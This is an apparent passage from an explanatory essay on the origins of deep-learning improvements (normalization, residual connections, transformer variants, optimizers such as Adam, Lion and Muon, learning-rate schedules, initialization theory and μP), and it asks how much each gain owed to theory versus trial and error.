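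*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) found that gradients can be a reasonable size and still be useless. In a deep plain network, the gradients for different inputs are almost uncorrelated, so a step that helps with one example does little for the next. Their correlation shrinks roughly as 1/2ᴸ with the number of layers L, compared with 1/√L for a network with shortcuts and batch normalization. At 50 layers, that is about 10⁻¹⁵ against 0.14.

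De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, explained why batch normalization and residual connections work so well together. Batch normalization gives each F(x) a variance of about 1 at the start of training, while the variance of x grows by about 1 with every block. By the fiftieth block, F(x) makes up only about 2% of the total variance, so the block passes on its input nearly unchanged. To test this, they removed batch normalization and multiplied each F(x) by a learned number that starts at zero. Deep residual networks then trained without any normalization.

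In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically that batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in fully connected networks at the start of training, so very deep ones cannot train without shortcuts. Ioffe and Szegedy had conjectured that it would help preserve the size of gradients. Yang's team also found that the gradients become far more even after a single training step, which may be why He's team saw nothing wrong with theirs.

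The measurements He and colleagues reported for residual connections still hold, as does their argument that a better deep network exists. Later accounts supplement their guess about why gradient descent fails to find that network, and De and Smith's account, in which blocks start out close to leaving their input unchanged, resembles the original idea. Santurkar's experiments, however, refuted the claim that batch normalization works by stabilizing the distribution of each layer's inputs, at least as researchers usually understand that claim, and no replacement explanation has won general agreement.

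### The transformer and its modifications

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out to train translation systems faster. An LSTM reads one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. Attention handles all positions of a training text at once. It also links any two words in a single step, whereas an LSTM has to pass the signal through every word between them. The paper's larger model set a record for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

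The ablation table in "Attention Is All You Need" mostly compares settings: the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side), the length of the keys, the size of the model, the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the position encoding. A single head scored 0.9 points lower than the best setting on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and 32 heads also did slightly worse than 8 or 16. No version in the table removes the shortcuts or the normalization, or replaces attention with another mechanism, so the evidence for the central idea was that the whole system beat earlier ones.

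One row did test a choice the team had given a reason for. They encoded positions with sine waves, partly in the hope that the model could then handle texts longer than any in its training data. Replacing the waves with learned numbers barely changed the score (25.7 instead of 25.8), but this comparison did not test longer texts. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) later tested them in *Train Short, Test Long* and found that models with sine waves get worse soon after a text exceeds the training length.

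"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) gave parallel training as the main reason for using the transformer, and that reason was correct. It explains why transformers train quickly, but not why they also became the standard design for images, speech and proteins, or why their lead over the LSTM grows with scale. The paper did not predict that growing lead.

Three years later, Noam Shazeer, one of its authors, tested changes to the feed-forward block in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The ordinary block multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function f, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated block computes two products and multiplies them together, element by element, before the final matrix:

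ordinary: f(xW₁)·W₂

gated: (f(xW) ⊗ xV)·W₂

The gated block has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made them a third smaller to keep the number of weights the same. The best ordinary block reached a loss of 1.677 and the best gated one 1.633. Even a gated block with no function f reached 1.648. Shazeer did not explain why the gated blocks did better and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". One of the gated blocks, SwiGLU, is now standard in many language models, including Meta's Llama.

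Most proposals came with more explanation but achieved less. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in a shared codebase at Google and compared them on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped tended to be small, to make the model larger or slower, or to have been originally developed in that same codebase.

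Gated activations were among the successes, but Shazeer had developed them in that codebase and was also an author of the comparison. Their adoption at other companies is better evidence that they work. The comparison may also have understated the benefits of other changes, since Narang's team mostly kept the settings tuned for the original transformer. Even so, a published reason and a published improvement together were a poor guide to whether a change would work elsewhere.

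### Transformers without normalization layers

Unlike the image networks of 2015, transformers use layer normalization, which takes the mean and standard deviation over a single token's activations, so the result does not depend on the rest of the mini-batch. A simpler version, RMSNorm, divides only by the root mean square, without subtracting the mean. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) recounts that RMSNorm's inventors reported that subtracting the mean took noticeable computing time and contributed little to quality. Most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm.

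In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues removed the normalization layers altogether. They plotted the output of normalization layers against the input in three trained transformers, one each for recognizing images, generating images and processing speech. In the later layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve.

The shape is surprising because, for any one token, layer normalization only subtracts one number and divides by another, which gives a straight line. But the lines have different slopes. If a token's activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an activation of 2 stays at 2. If the standard deviation is 50, an activation of 100 also becomes 2. With all tokens in one plot, small values follow a steep line and extreme ones are squashed. The curve resembled tanh, a standard function that rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels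 off at −1 and 1, so the team replaced every normalization layer with

DyT(x) = γ·tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number per layer. They called this Dynamic Tanh. In Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm. On one chip, the 7-billion-parameter model took 8.2% less time per training step. For language models, the team had to tune the starting value of α and add a learned scaling factor after the embeddings, and in early tests the method struggled to replace batch normalization in classic image networks.

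Zhu and colleagues hypothesized that normalization is indispensable because it squashes extreme values. In support, they showed that training broke down when they removed tanh and kept only the scaling. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up involving two of the team's five members, Jiachen Zhu and Zhuang Liu, suggests that the truth is more complicated. It compared many functions in an image classifier. Models using some functions that grow without limit, such as a signed version of ln(x² + 1), still trained, with only slightly lower accuracy, but those using faster-growing functions failed.

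Two studies suggest that a trained network can do without the squashing that normalization layers do, even if it needed something like it to get through early training. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced the 25 normalization layers of a trained language model the size of GPT-2, one after another, with fixed linear maps, which do not squash anything. After some further training, the loss was only 0.0087 higher. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that phases out normalization during training. The method was fragile only when the researchers also removed the final layer.

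Tanh may not work because it resembles normalization, either. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm after the fact, and also arrives at another function that treats extreme values more like normalization does. If the resemblance explained tanh's performance, that function should do better than tanh. In Chen's comparison, a function of the same form did slightly worse, reaching 82.3% compared with 82.6% for tanh. The error function, erf, which comes from the bell curve, did best at 82.8%.

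Derf, Chen and colleagues' version of erf, only matched layer normalization in a language model the size of GPT-2, with a loss of 2.94. Across all their tasks, both Derf and Dynamic Tanh fitted the training data less closely than normalization did, which suggests that their advantage elsewhere comes from memorizing less. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) supports this for Dynamic Tanh. With 1 million training tokens, about half of its activations were on the flat parts of the curve, which limits what a network can memorize. The share fell to 23% with 118 million tokens, and the layer behaved much like ordinary normalization. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so they may gain some speed from the change but probably little accuracy.

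### Did wrong explanations still help?

Ioffe and Szegedy might never have tried batch normalization if they had not worried about covariate shift. Others also built on the idea. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) presents a method for removing the shift without mini-batches, and *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) still had the same goal two years after Santurkar's experiments. Even Chen and colleagues, in 2025, suggest that centring a function's outputs on zero could reduce internal covariate shift. A wrong explanation can lead researchers to a part of the network where changes improve results, and this one led them to the size of activations, which does matter.

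It is less clear how much credit the explanation deserves. Ioffe and Szegedy also relied on a 1998 finding that networks train faster when their inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Extending this to every layer would have led to much the same design. The explanation could also have led researchers to reject good methods because they didn't reduce the shift in distributions. Santurkar's team found that other ways of normalizing worked about as well as batch normalization, even though they made the distributions shift more than in a network without normalization.

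No one has collected a sample of changes that were tried without a reason, so we can't tell how often such changes succeed, and the matter remains unsettled. The results of Narang's team suggest that having a reason does not raise the odds of success by much. The reply is probably right that researchers need some way of choosing what to try, and that a half-true idea is better than none. But that requires only a plausible idea and a reliable test, and in none of these cases did the idea depend on knowing what particular weights compute.

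### Where these gains came from

Batch normalization, RMSNorm and gated activations all came from trial and error. The work on batch normalization was guided by an idea about layer inputs that turned out to be largely wrong, and RMSNorm was also meant to reduce computation. Residual connections began with the training error, which can be measured without examining the weights, and a theoretical argument that a better network must exist. But Kaiming He's team kept the shortcuts because they lowered the error, so the method came mostly from trial and error. The transformer's inventors reasoned from hardware limits, choosing attention largely because it runs in parallel, and settled the details by trial and error.

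Dynamic Tanh is the only one of these designs that began with a look inside trained networks. Zhu and colleagues plotted the sizes of activations without asking what the activations represented, so their work belongs with training statistics, although they made the plots after training. Dynamic Tanh's successor, Derf, came from a search through candidate functions. Mechanistic insight produced none of these gains. Veit's experiments in deleting layers came closest to such insight, but they helped to explain residual networks that were already in use.

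## How were optimizers and learning-rate schedules found?

An optimizer determines how each training step changes a network's weights. A better optimizer can train the same network on the same text to a given loss in fewer steps. Developers have trained most large language models with Adam, an optimizer whose original mathematical justification contained an error.

### How Adam works

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate η for all weights, which causes problems when their gradients g differ greatly in size. With η = 0.001, a gradient of 10 moves its weight by 0.01, while a gradient of 0.01 moves its weight by only 0.00001. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Developers usually add momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps.

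Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, kept two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. After t steps, Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. With the corrected values m̂ and v̂, the update is

w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

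On the first step, a gradient of 10 gives m = 1 and v = 0.1, which the correction turns into m̂ = 10 and v̂ = 100. The weight moves by 0.001 × 10/10 = 0.001. A gradient of 0.01 gives m̂ = 0.01 and v̂ = 0.0001, so its weight also moves by 0.001. If the large gradient flips to −10 on the second step, m̂ falls to about −0.5 while v̂ stays at 100, so the weight moves back by only 0.00005. Adam takes much shorter steps when successive gradients conflict than when they agree.

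Most developers now use AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's version of Adam, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It applies this shrinkage, called weight decay, separately from Adam's division by √v̂.

### An error in the proof

Kingma and Ba designed Adam to combine the strengths of two earlier optimizers: AdaGrad, which works well when gradients are usually zero, and RMSProp, which works well with a loss function that changes over time. They also derived some of Adam's useful properties mathematically. For example, the learning rate roughly caps the size of each step, so a developer can choose it without knowing how large the gradients will be.

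Kingma and Ba offered a proof about Adam's regret on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. Regret is the total amount by which the losses during training exceed those of the best fixed weights. They concluded that regret grows no faster than √T over T steps, so the average per step approaches zero as T grows. They acknowledged that this analysis did not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. For networks they relied on experiments, in which Adam often beat the alternatives.

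Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that Adam's convergence proof fails even for convex losses. Kingma and Ba had wrongly assumed that the effective learning rate, η/√v, never rises. It can rise because a large gradient soon fades from the running average v.

The counterexample has a single weight, confined between −1 and 1. Its gradient is a large positive number, such as 10, on every third step and −1 on the other two. The gradients add up to 8 over each three-step cycle, so the weight should go down to −1. If β₁ is 0 and β₂ is about 0.01, Adam divides the gradient of 10 by about 10 and the two gradients of −1 by about 1.4 and 1. In each cycle the weight moves down by 1.0 times the learning rate and up by 1.7 times it, so it ends at +1, the worst possible value.

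Nobody would choose those settings, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, including the defaults, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the largest v so far. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019), Tran and Le found a mistake in AMSGrad's proof too and supplied a new proof. AMSGrad has better guarantees, but Adam still appears to be more widely used, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026).

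*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the counterexamples do so little harm in practice. Reddi's team chose the settings first and then built a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas a developer has a fixed problem and can adjust the settings. Zhang's team proved that, for a fixed problem, Adam reaches or gets close to a point where the gradient is zero if β₂ is large enough and β₁ < √β₂. They published an early version of the proof in 2022. By then developers had been using Adam for eight years, including to train GPT-3, because it lowered the loss.

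### Why does Adam beat SGD on language?

Image classifiers often train about as well with SGD as with Adam, but language models usually do much worse with SGD. One early explanation was that text produces occasional extreme gradients, which disrupt SGD. Kunstner and others weakened this explanation in 2023 by showing that the gap remains when every step uses the whole training set, which removes the randomness of sampling batches.

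Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, attributed Adam's advantage to rare words, which hardly matter individually but together make up much of any text. In a simplified model, each word has its own weight, and the word's frequency π scales that weight's gradient. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the remaining error is (1 − ηπ)ᵗ times the original. A learning rate of 10 removes the error for a word with a frequency of 0.1 in one step, but for a word with a frequency of 0.0001, 37% of the error remains after 1,000 steps. A learning rate high enough to fix this would make training unstable for the common word. Adam avoids the problem because it divides the gradient by √v̂, which cancels π.

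To test this, Kunstner and colleagues altered MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which gradient descent and Adam both normally reach a loss of zero. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent then made almost no progress on the rare classes, which were half of the data, while Adam improved on both halves. They did not claim that rare words were the only cause.

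In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions in which SGD trains language models well. On a model with 160 million parameters, trained on 1.3 billion tokens, carefully tuned SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences but fell well behind with batches of 1,024. On a model with a billion parameters, SGD beat Adam with batches of 16. Rare words were just as rare in the small batches, so they cannot by themselves explain why SGD fell behind with large ones.

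Srećković and colleagues argue that Adam gains more than SGD from averaging gradients over a larger batch. Adam's steps depend mostly on the sign of each gradient, and a larger batch makes the sign more reliable. Up to a limit, the average progress of a sign-based step grows with the square root of the batch size, while SGD's average step stays the same. Adam's advantage is greatest with large batches, which large training runs need to keep thousands of chips busy.

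Even this explanation does not cover every case. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared Adam and SGD on text, images, genomes and graphs. Adam still beat SGD on genome data with only five tokens, all almost equally common, so the gap does not require rare tokens. Adam also beat SGD in a language model without attention. In every setting they tested, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied with the data and the architecture. In reinforcement learning where a program checks the answers, *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD matches or beats AdamW. Adam became standard long before anyone could say when it would help, and the explanations are still incomplete.

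### Warmup and decay

Developers also change the learning rate during a run. Warmup starts it near zero and raises it over the first few hundred or thousand steps. In 2015, Kaiming He's team found that a rate of 0.1 was slightly too large to start training their 110-layer network, so they used a simple form of warmup. They trained at 0.01 until the error had fallen a little, then switched to 0.1. The inventors of the transformer raised the rate steadily over the first 4,000 steps.

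One later explanation for warmup is that Adam's v is based on very few gradients at first, which makes the early steps erratic. This can't fully explain why warmup helps, since He's team used it with SGD, which has no v. Another explanation is that new networks often start where the loss curves sharply, so large steps overshoot, and small steps first move the weights to a flatter region. The length of the warmup also matters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues lowered the loss of a model with 130 million parameters from 3.298 to 3.282 by extending warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

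After warmup, the rate has to come down again. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights jumping around the low point they are approaching. Cosine decay, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in 2016, lowers the rate along half a wave:

η(t) = ½·η_max·(1 + cos(πt/T))

The learning rate falls to 85% of its maximum a quarter of the way through, 50% at the halfway point and 15% at three quarters. Loshchilov and Hutter meant to repeat the cycle several times, but developers of language models generally use it once. There is no theoretical reason to prefer the cosine, and the small differences that Gundlach's team found among common schedules suggest that its exact shape matters little.

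Its drawback is that developers must know T, the length of the run, in advance. A developer who decides to train for longer must start again or accept a poorly timed decay, and Kaplan's team drew wrong conclusions about scaling because of the same property. The warmup-stable-decay schedule, which Wen and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Hu and others, holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Developers can save the model before the decay and resume training from there later. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses this schedule for every model, with between 5 and 2,560 training tokens per parameter.

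With this schedule, the loss falls slowly for most of the run and then drops sharply during the decay. A later explanation compares the loss landscape to a river valley with steep sides. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides while moving quickly downstream. When the rate falls, they settle on the valley floor.

### Lion: an optimizer found by program search

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, had a computer search for an optimizer. Each candidate was a short program built from a set of 45 mathematical functions, and the search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. The computer scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took at most 20 minutes on one chip. It repeatedly picked two programs at random, copied the one with the better score, and inserted, deleted or changed one line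 of the copy. The new program replaced the oldest one.

The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. Starting from AdamW probably helped a lot, because good programs are rare. The best of over 2 million randomly generated programs was still clearly worse than AdamW. Many searches also found programs that kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so the team used larger tasks to choose among the results.

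The winning program contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that the team removed when they simplified it. What remained was Lion:

u = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)

w ← w − η·(u + λ·w)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

Here λ sets the weight decay. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, so it uses less memory. The team reported that Lion needed up to five times less compute to pretrain image models and up to two times less for language models, though on some large language datasets they found no significant difference from AdamW. Wen and colleagues later found that Lion trained about as fast as AdamW, at most 5% slower, and that its disadvantage grew with model size.

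### Muon: equalizing directions

Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024, and it was soon used in record runs in informal contests to train small models as fast as possible. Unlike Adam, which treats a matrix of weights as a list of separate numbers, Muon uses the matrix structure. A matrix stretches its inputs by various amounts along perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In a momentum matrix, a few directions usually dominate. Muon orthogonalizes the matrix, which means it keeps the directions but makes all the singular values roughly 1. For example, a momentum matrix with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere becomes one with roughly 1 in both diagonal positions.

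Calculating this exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the momentum matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats one calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

This turns singular values of 0.5 and 0.1 into about 0.77 and 0.71, nearly eliminating the fivefold difference. The optimizer then subtracts η times X from the weights. Developers still use AdamW for the weights that represent tokens and for the output layer.

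Muon's update can also be understood as the best one under a limit on how much a single step can change a layer's output. Among all updates that stretch no input by more than a factor of 1, the orthogonalized matrix lines up best with the momentum. Two of Muon's seven authors, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, had been developing theory of this kind, and others had published matrix-based optimizers years before. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its large model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon that also limits attention logits.

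### What happened when researchers retuned AdamW

Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW runs in these comparisons were badly tuned. They tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did.

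Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, Wen's team made training with that recipe up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, the fastest optimizer was about 1.4 times as fast with 130 million parameters, 1.3 times with 300 and 520 million, and 1.1 times with 1.2 billion. At that largest size, Muon averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15%. A curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

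That prediction now looks doubtful. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens. Both Muon and SOAP (which runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system) consistently beat AdamW. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, since the team used batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW deteriorated.

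At smaller scales, *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports these validation losses:

| Optimizer | 124 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 |
| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 |

Muon's loss was lower than AdamW's, but the gap shrank from 0.057 to 0.042 and then hardly changed. SOAP had the lowest losses, but at the largest size its steps took more than twice as long as AdamW's, while Muon's took 15% longer than AdamW's.

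Muon's extra computation can cancel its advantage. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), small models trained with Muon reached a lower loss than those trained with AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on the same data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because a standard implementation of Muon spent over half the time computing its updates. Muon was also more sensitive to poor tuning. With settings picked at random, its results were on average 13.7% worse than the best available, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

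Overall, the evidence favours Muon over AdamW for pretraining, but by much less than the factor of 2 claimed early on. In fine-tuning, Muon's advantage in loss is narrow and depends on a carefully lowered learning rate, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### What weak baselines imply

If a new method is carefully tuned and the old one uses default settings, the comparison mostly measures the tuning. In these papers, the new run often did need half as much compute as the old one, but a developer could have had most of that gain by adjusting AdamW's learning rate. A developer who had already done that would gain little by switching. Adding up published speed-ups therefore counts the gain from tuning AdamW several times.

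This weakens the case for many new optimizers, but not for trial and error. Wen's team found its largest gain in AdamW through a simple search, trying different values of one setting and comparing the final loss. Such a search is too expensive to repeat on a model that takes months to train, so developers have to carry settings over from smaller models, and theory can help them do that.

### Where these gains came from

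Adam came from a mixture of theory and trial and error. Kingma and Ba reasoned about step sizes before testing them, but their convergence proof was wrong, and Adam became the standard because of experiments. Warmup, cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay came from trial and error, and most of the explanations came later. Lion and the gains from retuning AdamW also came from trial and error, though a computer ran the trials for Lion. Muon draws more on theory than the others, since its central operation follows from a limit on how far a step may change a layer, but speed contests and large training runs established that it works. None of these gains came from training statistics or mechanistic insight.

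## Which improvements were derived from theory before they were tested?

Before training begins, a developer has to choose how large the random starting weights should be and how the learning rate should depend on the network's size. Researchers derived good answers to both questions mathematically, and the answers held up well when they trained networks. These derivations are the best evidence that deep learning did not advance by trial and error alone.

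### The size of the starting weights

A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs x by a weight w and adds up the products. If the weights are random, independent and zero on average, the variance of the sum y is

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E(x²)

where E(x²) is the average squared input. With a weight variance of 1/n, the sum has the same typical size as the inputs. With any other variance it grows or shrinks by some factor, and the next layer applies that factor again.

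Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, examined a common rule that drew weights evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. The variance of such weights is 1/(3n), so the variance of the signal falls to a third at every layer and to 1/243 after five. Gradients shrink in the same way as they travel backwards, except that n then counts the units in the next layer. If two neighbouring layers differ in size, no single variance suits both directions, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

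Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

They tested it in networks with five hidden layers and tanh units. The error fell from 27.15% to 15.60% on computer-drawn shapes and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The change made little difference on handwritten digits.

Glorot and Bengio used algebra to derive the new rule, but measurements had exposed the problem it addressed. Bradley had found in a 2009 dissertation that gradients shrink as they pass back through a newly initialized network. Glorot and Bengio also recorded activations and gradients throughout training. They saw, for example, that the top layer of some networks quickly got stuck near zero and blocked learning in the layers below.

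That algebra assumes units that are almost linear near zero, as tanh units are. It fails for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, corrected it. The sums y are as often negative as positive, so ReLU removes half of their average square, and from one layer to the next

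Var(y_new) = ½ · n · Var(w) · Var(y_old)

With a weight variance of 1/n, the signal's variance halves at each layer. After 50 layers it has fallen to 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, of its starting value. Doubling the weight variance to 2/n cancels the halving and keeps the signal's variance constant at any depth.

The formula also explained an earlier failure. Many developers had given all weights a standard deviation of 0.01, and with that setting, networks with more than eight convolutional layers (layers that apply small filters across an image) trained badly. One group had worked around this by training a shallow network first and building the deeper one on top of it. He and colleagues calculated that in one of that group's networks, which had ten convolutional layers, a standard deviation of 0.01 would make the gradient reaching the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than their own rule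 would.

In their experiments, a 30-layer network learned with a variance of 2/n and stalled completely with 1/n. But its error on ImageNet was 38.56%, compared with 33.82% for a 14-layer network, which did almost as well under the older rule (33.90%). The new rule probably improved accuracy indirectly, by letting the team train a 19-layer network without starting from a shallow one. They credited training it this way with most of the network's lead over the best earlier single model, but ran no ablation to check. Extra depth improved accuracy only later that year, when the same team added residual connections.

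### How far a signal can travel

Keeping signals at the right size isn't enough if all inputs end up looking the same. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, followed pairs of inputs through networks with random, untrained weights. They wrote the weight variance as σ²/n, and their results turn on one number:

χ = σ² · E[f′(y)²]

Here f′ is the slope of the activation function. If χ is below 1, any two inputs become more alike with every layer, and gradients vanish. If χ is above 1, even similar inputs drift apart until they look unrelated, and gradients explode. Information can survive to any depth only when χ = 1. The rule for ReLU satisfies this condition because ReLU's slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which gives 2 × ½ = 1. However, the full theory requires bounded activations, so it does not cover ReLU.

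For χ below 1, the difference between two inputs shrinks with depth l roughly as e^(−l/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ. A χ of 0.9 gives a ξ of about 9.5 layers, and a χ of 0.99 gives about 100. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and found that learning succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ, which would be 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ = 0.99. They observed the factor of 6 but could not derive it. The theory also predicted that dropout would limit the trainable depth no matter how close χ was to 1, and in the experiments even slight dropout limited it to about 100 layers.

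Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks and used it to train one with 10,000 layers, without batch normalization or residual connections. Besides setting χ to 1, they used orthogonal matrices for the starting weights, which preserve the length of every input, whereas independent random weights preserve it only on average. They also put all of each filter's starting weight at its centre, because the theory predicted that spatial detail would otherwise fade with depth. Switching to orthogonal weights alone let a 4,000-layer network reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits after 10,000 steps, while one with independent weights was below 60% after 90,000.

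For the most part, this made very deep networks trainable but did not produce better models. The 10,000-layer network classified 82% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A 50-layer network from the same study, which did not shrink the images early on, reached 89.9%, about the same as the best published result the team could find for tanh networks. Accuracy stopped improving with depth somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. The centred weights did help on new images, as the theory had suggested. A 2,048-layer network without them reached only about 70%. Xiao and colleagues had wanted to learn whether residual connections and batch normalization only make training easier, and they concluded that these components probably make the models themselves better.

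### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The second choice, the learning rate, had a more direct effect on large language models. Searching for the best rate at full size takes too much compute, and developers can't simply copy it from a small model. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) report that widening an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer shifted the best learning rate about tenfold.

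When a unit's n inputs are multiplied by random starting weights, the products partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √n, and a starting weight variance of 1/n offsets that growth. But a gradient step changes all of the unit's weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes mostly add up, and their total grows with n.

Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, η, at each step, so one step can change a unit's weighted sum of inputs more in a wider layer. With inputs of size 1 and η = 0.001, the sum can change by 0.001 × 256 ≈ 0.26 in a layer of width 256 and by about 4.1 in a layer of width 4,096. Dividing the wider layer's learning rate by 16 makes the two changes equal.

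Lowering the rate for the whole network would create a new problem. A token's embedding goes into the network directly, without a sum over the width, so its change per step does not grow in wider models. At a rate low enough for the other layers, the embeddings would hardly learn. The solution, maximal update parametrization (μP), has separate rules for separate kinds of weights. For Adam, they depend on the width n as follows:

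| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights, including embeddings | constant | constant |
| Hidden weights | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output weights | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n |

The standard approach uses one learning rate throughout and gives the output weights a variance proportional to 1/n. μP also changes attention. Transformers usually divide the product of a query and a key by √d, where d is the length of each. This scaling suits queries and keys that are random lists of numbers, but training makes them correlated, so μP divides by d instead.

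Under these rules, a training step changes the activations in every layer by an amount that does not depend on the network's width. As the network gets wider, its behaviour approaches a limit, whereas under the standard rules some quantities grow without bound. The curve relating the learning rate to the final loss should then approach a limit too, so the best learning rate should stop changing with width. A developer can find that rate with a narrow network and use the same base rate for a wide one. According to *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026), the condition can also be written as a bound on how much a layer's weights, and each update to them, may stretch an input. Muon's update follows from the same kind of bound.

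Yang and Hu's team tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They cut the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, searched at random for good settings on this small model and copied them to the large one. The whole search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model once. The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and performed about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size across a set of benchmarks.

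By mistake, the rerun used a different position encoding, and the μP model needed more precise arithmetic to keep it from breaking down. Either could account for some of the difference in loss. A smaller test on translation was better controlled because both methods had the same amount of computing, enough for direct tuning to run 5 trials on the full model or for μP to run 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median BLEU score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for μP. Copying settings from the narrow model without μP made training fail.

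### Does the theory explain why the settings transfer?

Tuning on a small model is useful only if, as width grows, the best learning rate stops changing before the loss stops improving. Otherwise the large model would be unnecessary. Yang and Hu's team found in experiments that this happens, but acknowledged that their theory gave no reason to expect it. A formal proof that the learning rate transfers across widths came only with Hayou's 2026 work, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), and it covers only linear networks.

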